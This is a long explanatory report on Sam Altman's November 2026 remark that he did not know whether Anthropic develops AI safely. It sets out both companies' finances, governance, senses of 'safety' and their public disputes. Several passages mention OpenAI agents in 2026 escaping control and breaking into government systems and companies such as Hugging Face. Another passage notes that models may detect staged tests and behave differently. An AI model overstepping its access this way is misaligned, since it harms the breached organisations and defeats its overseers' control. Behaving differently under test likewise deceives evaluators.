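# Sam Altman's remark on whether Anthropic's AI development is safe, November 2026

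## The two companies and why their safety claims matter

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit that he did not know whether its rival Anthropic was developing artificial intelligence safely. He added that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*), and he called for more caution in the AI race. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day.

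Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Altman and others founded OpenAI, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, as a non-profit laboratory in 2015. Anthropic makes a competing family of models, Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president.

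*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several unnamed former employees who said the group left mainly because it felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. These recollections give only one side of the dispute. In public, the founders emphasize what they set out to build. At the stock market listing, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can also make money, so that other developers have to compete on safety.

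That strategy only works if Anthropic stays near the front commercially, which puts it under pressure to move faster and take less care because rivals may get ahead. People in the field call this the race dynamic, and OpenAI faces it too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within a fortnight around the start of June both companies warned that frontier AI was advancing faster than regulation, released new flagship models and filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

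Those papers were drafts of an S-1. Before a company can hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in the United States, it must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The S-1 describes the company's finances, its ownership and the risks of buying its shares. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and Williams (2026) read all 421 pages for *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. The SEC does not vouch for what a company writes in an S-1, and a standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says so. The statements about safety in the filing are therefore Anthropic's own account, though investors can sue over any that are false.

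### What each company sells

孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, relays figures from the technology news site The Information that put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in October, the great majority of whom pay nothing. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT users and, since early 2026, has also shown them advertising. It sells businesses a programming tool called Codex and access to its models through an API, which lets customers build the models into their own software and pay for what they use. Businesses and consumers each account for about half of its revenue.

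Anthropic depends far more on businesses. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the S-1, calculates that customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions, including both company and individual plans, supplied the rest. Anthropic did not disclose how many people use Claude, but it did disclose figures on business users' spending. Those who do not use its programming agent, Claude Code, spent under $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those who do use it spent about 20 times as much. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, so Anthropic earns the most when its models do long stretches of work on their own.

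Comparing the two companies' accounts for July to September 2026 requires some care. OpenAI is private, and its revenue figure comes from an unnamed person who described a 10 November investor call to Bloomberg. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from an amended S-1, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) also gives the number of Anthropic's large customers.

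| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | about $17 billion | The Straits Times |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% | The Straits Times |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million | 孙; Nolan |
| Customers | nearly 100 million paying users | about 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 a year each | 孙; Rijo |

Accounting differences inflate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. When a cloud company such as Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of the income from some partner channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). This makes a large difference because cloud companies handled about 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year. If that proportion held in the third quarter, roughly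 $8 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion passed through them, and they would have had to keep around 85% of it for Anthropic's revenue to drop to OpenAI's level. So Anthropic was probably still ahead in the autumn, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

Both companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' cheaper models may have forced some of these reductions. By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Williams calculates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments, while its best quarter so far brought in $17 billion.

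One way to get there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), who has followed Anthropic for years, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve it. This makes the race dynamic a stated business risk. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering.

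### Who controls each company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. In its S-1, Anthropic describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives directors legal protection if they turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it does much less to compel them to do so, because only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The Irish Times expected the listing to make Anthropic the most valuable public benefit corporation (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

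Anthropic has added an unusual body to this form, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised the company, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics who gain the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. By late 2026 the Trust had that power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove most of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Shortly before the offering, the Trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, and one of those four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

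In *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says the trustees should concern themselves with extreme events. For example, they should make sure executives have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting market leadership above everything else. Anthropic does not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday commercial decisions.

The seven founders balance the Trust's power through a company they own, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Employees hold another special class of stock that votes on only a few questions. Mowshowitz reads these terms to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would come to run Anthropic only after enough founders had left. Outsiders cannot fully check how strong the Trust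 is because, as loops notes, Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs it.

OpenAI has a similar legal form. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and left control with the original non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and a safety committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model. The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company at the time of the change, so it gains when OpenAI's value rises. Anthropic's Trust has no such stake, but it picks only part of Anthropic's board. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, holds shares in the company worth at least $30 billion, and Altman holds none.

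These structures determine who could order either company to slow down or withhold a product. The law leaves those people a great deal of room to decide whether to give that order and lose ground to the other company.

### Four things "safe" can mean

People who argue about whether an AI developer is safe often mean different things by "safe". Brockman, speaking beside Altman at the summit, said that models had become capable enough that the industry had to think about safety, security and alignment. He seemed to treat these as separate jobs, which they are, and it helps to split them a little further.

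In the most familiar sense, a developer is safe if people cannot easily misuse its models, for example to design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train models to refuse such requests, filter what users type and what the models produce, and close offenders' accounts. Outsiders can check much of this work by buying access to a model and trying to get around its safeguards.

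A model can also do damage that no user asked for. Researchers use the term "alignment" for getting a model to behave as its developers intend, including when it works alone for hours and nobody reads each step. OpenAI had an alignment failure in 2026, when its agents slipped out of control and broke into government systems and several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Filtering users' requests does little to prevent harm that starts with the model. Such harm is also harder to test for, because a model that behaves well in a staged test may behave differently in real work, or may detect that it is being tested.

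Safety also depends on the security of the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and strip out the safeguards, so a single theft could undo the benefit of excellent filters and a well-behaved model. Anthropic says its Trust might, for example, insist on security strong enough to withstand a nation state. A rival has almost no way to judge a company's security from outside until a break-in becomes public.

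The last sense of safety concerns how fast a company builds more capable systems compared with how fast it learns to test and control them. A developer that does well on the other three may still be reckless if it builds each new model before anyone understands the previous one. Recursive self-improvement adds to this concern because AI systems that do the research could shorten the time between models while the people checking them work no faster. People in the field call a deliberate slowdown that lets safety work keep up "pacing".

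The two companies' claims are also hardest to compare on pace. Withholding a model from the public limits misuse, but it doesn't slow development if the company keeps using that model to build the next one. A developer that believes its rivals are careless can also argue that its own speed serves safety, because a careful company should be in front. Anthropic's "race to the top" rests partly on that argument. A rival would need to know what Anthropic is building now to test it, but the newest systems exist inside a company before anyone outside can use them.

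## What Altman said at the DealBook Summit

The DealBook Summit is a yearly New York Times conference for people in business, technology and politics. Andrew Ross Sorkin, a Times columnist, founded it and conducts the main-stage interviews. His guest list for 18 November 2026 included Altman, US Vice President JD Vance, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and Elon Musk, according to 凤凰网's *索尔金公布交易录峰会嘉宾阵容* (2026). Altman appeared with Brockman, and Sorkin presumably interviewed them.

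Katz reported in the entertainment news site TheWrap that Altman, asked directly about Anthropic's safety practices, replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." Altman then said of the industry as a whole, "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," and added, "I think this is a time where more caution, not less caution, is warranted."

Katz paraphrases the question, so it is unclear how pointed Altman's reply was. "I don't know" is fairly neutral if Sorkin asked whether Anthropic was safe, but it sounds more pointed if he asked whether Anthropic was as careful as it claims to be.

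Katz's report was online by 10:48 a.m. in New York. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* that Anthropic was due to set the price of its shares later that day. Altman therefore spoke hours before Anthropic priced its initial public offering.

Katz is the source for the exact wording of Altman's answer about Anthropic. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, summarized the Times' coverage and reported Altman's views on safety at some length, but left out that answer. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* also left it out. Constantin led with Altman's comments on Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia six days earlier.

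### What the answer asserts

Altman's "I don't know" was a statement about his own knowledge, not a judgment that Anthropic is safe or unsafe. How believable it is depends on what he meant by "safe". He could have had an informed opinion about Anthropic's protections against misuse, and he could have read its published Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic needs as its models become more capable. But it is easy to believe that he didn't know how secure Anthropic's model weights were or how its unreleased models behaved.

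Altman's claim that Anthropic doesn't "really know what we're doing" is a guess about what other people know, and he hedged it with "I think". It also changes the subject from whether a company is safe to whether a rival knows what that company is doing. This makes sense if he meant that he couldn't judge Anthropic's safety because he couldn't see its work. But he would then also be conceding that one of OpenAI's closest competitors, founded by his own former colleagues, can't tell whether OpenAI is safe.

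Two days before the summit, OpenAI said it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, to assess its models, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI and other AI companies had also signed a voluntary agreement to assess risks and work with outside evaluators. Depending on how much access they get, such evaluators might learn things that a competitor never will, and so may be better placed to judge a company. Altman's answer leaves open whether anyone outside the two companies knows enough to judge them.

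Altman used "fog of war", a military expression for how little commanders know about the enemy during a battle, to describe companies that compete without reliable knowledge of what their rivals are doing. He complained about both the racing and the ignorance, and it is hard to tell which he thought mattered more. The difference affects the remedy, because companies should slow down if racing is the problem, but if ignorance is the problem, they could keep their speed and tell each other more, perhaps through inspectors whom both sides trust. Altman also assumed that a race becomes more dangerous when competitors don't know what the others are doing, which needs a separate argument.

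The call for "more caution" is the vaguest part. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, governments or everyone should be more careful. He also gave no way to measure caution, such as a test a model must pass or a minimum delay before release, so almost any developer could agree with him without changing anything. OpenAI proposed limits only later.

### Caution and control in the rest of the session

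Elsewhere in the interview, Altman said that OpenAI had to balance safety against continued progress and couldn't please everyone, according to 凤凰网. He said that if the company simply floored the accelerator, people would beg it not to kill them all. He described OpenAI's approach as "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems in stages and learning from how they behave in use. In his view, the only known way to make the technology safe is to bring it into contact with reality.

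So Altman's idea of caution allows a company to release a model before anyone fully understands it, because the company expects to learn important things only after release. This is reasonable when mistakes are small and reversible, but much harder to defend if a single failure could do permanent damage. Altman described the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organizations as lessons in a learning process, but those organizations had not agreed to take part in it.

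Altman had sounded less cautious six weeks earlier. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that he argued the world should accept some risk from misuse, scams and hacking because AI's benefits far outweigh them, and that he pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development. But he also said that people should not accept "catastrophic risks", according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These remarks are consistent with the caution he asked for in November if that caution concerned catastrophes, but he didn't draw that distinction in the answer that Katz quotes.

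Altman was clearer about the loss of human control, one possible catastrophe. According to EconoTimes, he said that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or even advocate doing so. He thought control could pass to AI by accident or by design.

Altman's worry about losing control of AI by accident is related to his complaint about racing. A company under pressure from rivals might let its AI systems do more of the research with fewer checks, and so give up a lot of control without deciding to. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* presents Altman as mainly worried that people will give up control willingly, and contrasts him with Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's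 ability to steer AI systems. The article overstates the difference between them, because Altman had also mentioned accidents.

Two days before DealBook, Altman told an event held by the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI does use AI to develop new models faster. He denied that the company simply presses a button and leaves the AI to improve itself, according to 박 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 "젠슨 황은 내 영웅…영웅도 결점은 있어"*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an obvious way to check such an assurance from the other, which is probably the best illustration of the fog that Altman complained about.

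Even so, better information might not settle whether a company is safe. Altman said that he and Brockman disagree about the risks and about the steps needed to keep humans in control, although they discuss their differences and work toward a shared position. EconoTimes does not report who is more worried or which safeguards they disagree about. They run the same company and can presumably see much the same evidence. If they still disagree, Altman wouldn't necessarily know whether Anthropic's approach is safe even after a full tour of its laboratories. He would also need a standard to judge it by, and his verdict wouldn't carry much weight at Anthropic unless the company accepted that standard.

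### How the wording changed on the way to the headline

Anyone who found Katz's report through a search engine or a social network would have seen a headline and a short summary before the quotation. The headline and summary differ from Altman's answer in several small ways that together make a significant difference.

| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Altman's quoted answer | "I don't know" |
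| Headline | "Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe Ahead of IPO" |
| Subheading | The race "requires greater caution and shared safety standards" |
| Summary for search and social media | "questions whether Anthropic's AI approach is safe" |

The headline is accurate, though it ties the remark to the share offering, which the quoted answer doesn't mention. The summary is less fair because it says Altman "questions" whether the development is safe. That word normally implies a suspicion that it isn't, but someone who doesn't know may lean neither way. It also suggests that Altman raised the matter himself, when he was answering a direct question.

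A bigger problem is that the headline, subheading and summary all leave out his claim that Anthropic doesn't know what OpenAI is doing. Without that claim, the lack of knowledge seems one-sided, and only Anthropic's safety seems to be in doubt.

The subheading, by contrast, may make the answer sound more constructive than it was. In the quoted remark, Altman calls for caution but doesn't mention shared standards. He may well favor them, but anyone who cites the remark as a call for common rules is relying on Katz's summary of his position.

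Only Katz built a story around Anthropic. 凤凰网's headline was about the balance between safety and development, and EconoTimes' was about human control over AI. If Altman went to the summit to raise doubts about a competitor, he did it quietly enough that other outlets took their headlines from other parts of the interview.

### A plea for common rules or a dig at a rival

On a charitable reading, Altman meant that neither company can see enough of the other's work to judge it, so the industry needs shared standards and a way to check that everyone follows them. His answer supports this reading, because he said that Anthropic "also" lacks knowledge and blamed the race dynamic without accusing Anthropic of carelessness. Brockman likewise described the new attention to safety as a cultural shift for the whole industry, 凤凰网 reports.

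It also fits Altman's earlier statements. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September he said AI companies needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming. He also says "I don't know" about companies that aren't competitors. *'Heroes have flaws'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the Semafor event he said he didn't know enough to say whether Huang should return to Nvidia. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that year, so Altman had no reason to disparage Nvidia.

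The less charitable reading is that Altman cast doubt on a rival just before it sold shares to the public. His refusal to vouch for Anthropic hurts it more than it would hurt most companies, because safety is central to how Anthropic presents itself. Treating the two companies alike looks generous, but it can also help OpenAI, which had come under growing scrutiny after its agents' break-ins. If nobody can tell what anyone else is doing, Anthropic can't claim to be the more careful of the two, and Altman doesn't have to identify any fault in its work.

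Altman's treatment of Huang can also be held against him. At DealBook, Altman again declined to give a view on Huang's return and said the world didn't need "another set of random opinions" about it. But he praised Huang warmly and said it was hard to imagine the AI industry without him. He also declined to judge Anthropic, but his quoted answer includes nothing kind about the company.

The remark is also in some tension with Altman's statement in September that he was "confident" the industry could police AI safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026). It is hard to see how companies could police one another while the head of one doesn't know whether a leading competitor works safely. He may have had in mind a future arrangement with outside evaluators, or he may have changed his mind in the two months since. A critic could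 reply that his doubts surfaced at a convenient time for him.

The timing is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it looks, because Altman didn't choose the date of the summit or bring up Anthropic's safety. He could have guessed that the question was coming, but almost any answer would have caused him trouble, since praise would have helped a competitor sell its shares and criticism would have looked like sabotage. 박 reports that when the Semafor interviewer asked whether investors would still have money for OpenAI once Anthropic had listed, Altman said he wasn't worried, because demand had exceeded supply over the past year. That makes a financial motive a little less likely, though the head of a company planning its own offering would be unlikely to admit to being worried.

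On balance, Altman's wording better supports the charitable reading. The case against him depends mostly on when he spoke and what he left out, and neither is good evidence of what he intended. Still, he could have avoided the omission by saying that Anthropic appeared to take safety seriously but that he had no way to confirm it. His argument about the fog of war would have been just as strong, and the answer would have been much harder to hear as a dig.

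## Earlier public disputes between Altman and Anthropic

Listeners had some reason to suspect a dig, because Altman and Anthropic's leaders had been criticizing each other in public for almost a year. Some of these disputes were about money and others were about safety, and often a company's position on safety also suited its business.

### Amodei's warning about spending

Amodei had appeared on the same stage a year earlier, at the DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, where Sorkin asked him whether the AI industry was in a bubble. Amodei said he was confident about the technology but worried about the finances, because a small error of timing could ruin some companies even if AI did everything they promised. "There are some players who are YOLOing," he said, using slang for reckless gambling, from "you only live once". *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, written from the summit for the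 technology newsletter Sources, reported that Sorkin pressed him for names and he refused to give any. The article said he was clearly referring to OpenAI.

Amodei argued that because data centers take one or two years to build, a company has to buy computing power for 2027 before it knows what it will earn that year. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, but he couldn't say whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. If the company bought too little computing power it would lose customers, and if it bought too much it could go bankrupt. He called the range of possible revenue the "cone of uncertainty" and said Anthropic tried to buy an amount it could afford even if revenue was near the bottom of that range.

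Amodei also discussed "circular deals", in which a chip supplier such as Nvidia invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's chips. He admitted that Anthropic had made some of these deals, on a smaller scale than others. He said the danger came from piling them up until a company needed $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) also summarized his main point as being that some competitors had committed too much.

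Sources reports no reply from Altman. The dispute was about business, though enormous bills also give a company a reason to hurry. Amodei's criticism has since become awkward for Anthropic because the company has made huge spending commitments of its own, which are the kind of bet he warned about. Its revenue grew very fast in the meantime, so the commitments aren't necessarily reckless by Amodei's own test.

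### The Super Bowl advertisements and the New Delhi photograph

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic released four commercials that mocked advertising inside chatbot conversations. It had bought time for two of them during that Sunday's Super Bowl. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* describes one in which a man asks a chatbot how to talk to his mother, and the advice turns into a plug for an invented dating site called Golden Encounters. OpenAI was the obvious target, since it had started testing ads in a cheaper version of ChatGPT a few weeks before.

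Altman answered the same day with a long post on X. He said the commercials were funny and had made him laugh, but he called them "clearly dishonest", saying OpenAI would never run advertisements that way. His objection had merit, because the commercials showed something OpenAI had promised not to do. According to TechRadar, OpenAI had said that its advertisements would appear below ChatGPT's answers, be clearly labeled, and not affect what the answers said. But satire exaggerates, and a company may not keep a promise made at the start of a test once it depends on the advertising income.

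Fortune (2026) quoted marketing analysts who thought the campaign had worked. One argued that OpenAI couldn't easily rebut it because the company had already signaled that it would use advertising to meet its growth targets. Anthropic could swear off ad revenue at much less cost, since it earns most of its money from businesses.

In his post, Altman also accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people" and called the company "authoritarian". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The dispute had begun over how to pay for chatbots, but it became partly about who gets to use AI and on whose terms, an issue Altman kept raising for the rest of the year.

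Two weeks later, on 19 February, Altman and Amodei shared a stage at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Prime Minister Narendra Modi clasped hands with Altman on one side and Google's Sundar Pichai on the other, then urged all 13 technology leaders present to raise their hands in a chain, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Altman and Amodei raised their fists instead of taking each other's hands, and the moment went viral. Mukesh (2026) reports in *Here's Why Sam Altman & Dario Amodei Refused To Hold Hands* that Altman later said he had been "confused" about what to do. His explanation is plausible. The incident did not concern safety or business, and it is poor evidence of how the two companies deal with each other.

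### The Pentagon contract

The next dispute started with Altman taking Anthropic's side. Claude was the first AI model the US military had built into its most sensitive work. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that launch strikes without human oversight. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI in either way, but it wanted to be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and objected to a private company dictating how the government could use technology for national security. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions, according to Bond and Brumfiel's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

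The evening before the deadline, Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that the matter now concerned the whole industry. In the memo, which Axios obtained for *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he also said that OpenAI would seek its own deal to put its models on classified systems. Axios pointed out that such a deal could let OpenAI replace Anthropic. Altman warned staff that doing the right thing might not "look good" in the short term.

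On 27 February the Trump administration said it was labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which marks a supplier as a danger to national security. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In the announcement, which Fortune (2026) quotes, Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and said they should all be willing to accept them.

Whether OpenAI had kept its red lines depends on how the contract works. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) explains that OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but had the contract cite existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept the right to build technical limits, including software that screens requests and refuses any that appear to cross a red line, and possibly extra training to make the models resist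 such requests.

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that these layers protected people better than a contract alone could. She said Anthropic had relied on contractual rules because the models it supplied to the military already had some of their usual safeguards removed. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because the Pentagon would always have some room to interpret the terms.

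Critics found gaps in the published terms. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the Pentagon can change its own weapons policies at any time, and that the published wording didn't require it to keep the current ones. He thought the surveillance terms were firmer because they seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of existing law. But he added that nobody could judge the limits without the full contract, which OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly called the extra terms "window dressing".

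Mulligan also conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying commercial data, such as phone location records. Kahn writes that The Atlantic had reported that Anthropic was particularly worried about the Pentagon using AI to analyze this kind of data. The two companies may therefore have meant different things by the red line they both announced. The technical limits may not resolve that difference either, because software that screens requests would need a definition of mass surveillance to enforce.

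The backlash came quickly. Many OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Altman took questions on X that weekend and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good." He said he had hurried to calm the fight between the military and the AI industry. He also called the labeling of Anthropic "a very bad decision" and hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. OpenAI then reopened the terms. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 March that independent analysts and some OpenAI staff wanted outside lawyers to read the whole contract. In a memo that week, Amodei described Altman as "mendacious", according to TechCentral.ie.

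On 5 March, at a Morgan Stanley conference in San Francisco, Altman said it was "bad for society" if companies stopped working with the government because they disliked who was in charge. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, also quotes him as saying that the government is "supposed to be more powerful than private companies". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It’s Bad For Society'* (2026) took his remarks as an attack on Anthropic. If so, he described Anthropic's actions poorly, because the company had objected to two uses of its model, whoever was in office, and had said before the deadline that it meant to keep negotiating.

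Altman's position was also closer to Anthropic's than the speech suggested. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, saying it would violate the Constitution. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to refuse if a government asked for such surveillance, much as Anthropic did.

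Altman's statements can be reconciled. He could share Anthropic's limits but think that law and software enforce them better than a company's veto, and that elected officials should make the final decision. He could also oppose punishing a competitor while taking the work it lost. The dispute concerned safety, because the companies disagreed about how to enforce the limits. It also concerned business, and OpenAI gained a contract by being more flexible.

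According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld a parallel version under a different law in September, a ruling that still stood in mid-November. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on the 13th of that month to rehear the case.

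### Mythos and the bomb shelter

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company chose not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in important open-source software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the partners received $100 million in credits to use Mythos.

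OpenAI's first known reaction was a memo to staff from Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should control AI. She also said that Anthropic's accounting inflated its annualized revenue by $8 billion and that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. In December, Amodei had criticized unnamed rivals for nearly the opposite of that last fault.

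Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly. He said OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic because the caricatures encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. The memo and his reply both appear in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Altman made a similar charge on Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, released on 21 April 2026, in which he and Brockman were guests. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos. He compared the marketing to selling bomb shelters.

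The comparison is ambiguous. Altman may have accepted that Mythos was dangerous and objected only to Anthropic profiting from a danger it had helped create, since shelters are worth buying if the bombs are real. But his talk of fear-based marketing suggests that the seller exaggerates, and many people would have heard it that way.

If Altman did mean that Anthropic had exaggerated, what OpenAI did next counts against him. On 7 May, within weeks of the podcast, OpenAI also restricted a security model of its own, opening a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted people who defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who put the model roughly level with Mythos, and Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test.

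That doesn't clear Anthropic of Altman's charge about marketing. The credits made its partners' first use of Mythos free, which doesn't fit well with the picture of Anthropic as a shelter salesman, but free access is also a common way to win customers. Anthropic could have described the danger accurately and still benefited from the publicity. The dispute again involved both safety and business, and Altman's joke made them harder to discuss separately.

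### Accepting some harm

Over the summer Altman's criticism became less personal. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said he worried that AI could escape human control. He also worried about people so frightened of this that they would give up "a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies in charge. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he almost certainly meant Amodei, though he didn't name him.

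Altman's October remarks to Politico about accepting some harm from AI were more direct. He was answering a question about how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"*. Kanchwala reports in *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* that Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between the companies on regulation.

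Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports Altman's reasoning that people would do far more good than bad with AI. Altman said some people think AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. He understood that view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". The catastrophic risks he would not accept included a serious loss of control to AI.

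An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. This addresses the worry that regulation would burden everybody who builds or uses AI. It doesn't address Altman's other worry, that a handful of companies would end up holding the most powerful systems, because those companies are the ones that build frontier models. But regulating those companies is very different from handing the technology to one laboratory. By describing that extreme view, Altman made his differences with Anthropic seem wider than the proposed rules would.

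OpenAI also has a stake in this argument. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports critics' claim that both companies' support for some regulation could favor the leading laboratories over smaller competitors. Platformer lists several OpenAI efforts to weaken or defeat AI laws, including lobbying against a California safety bill and the European Union's AI Act. A company that wants fewer rules has a commercial reason to describe its competitor's proposals as a bid for control.

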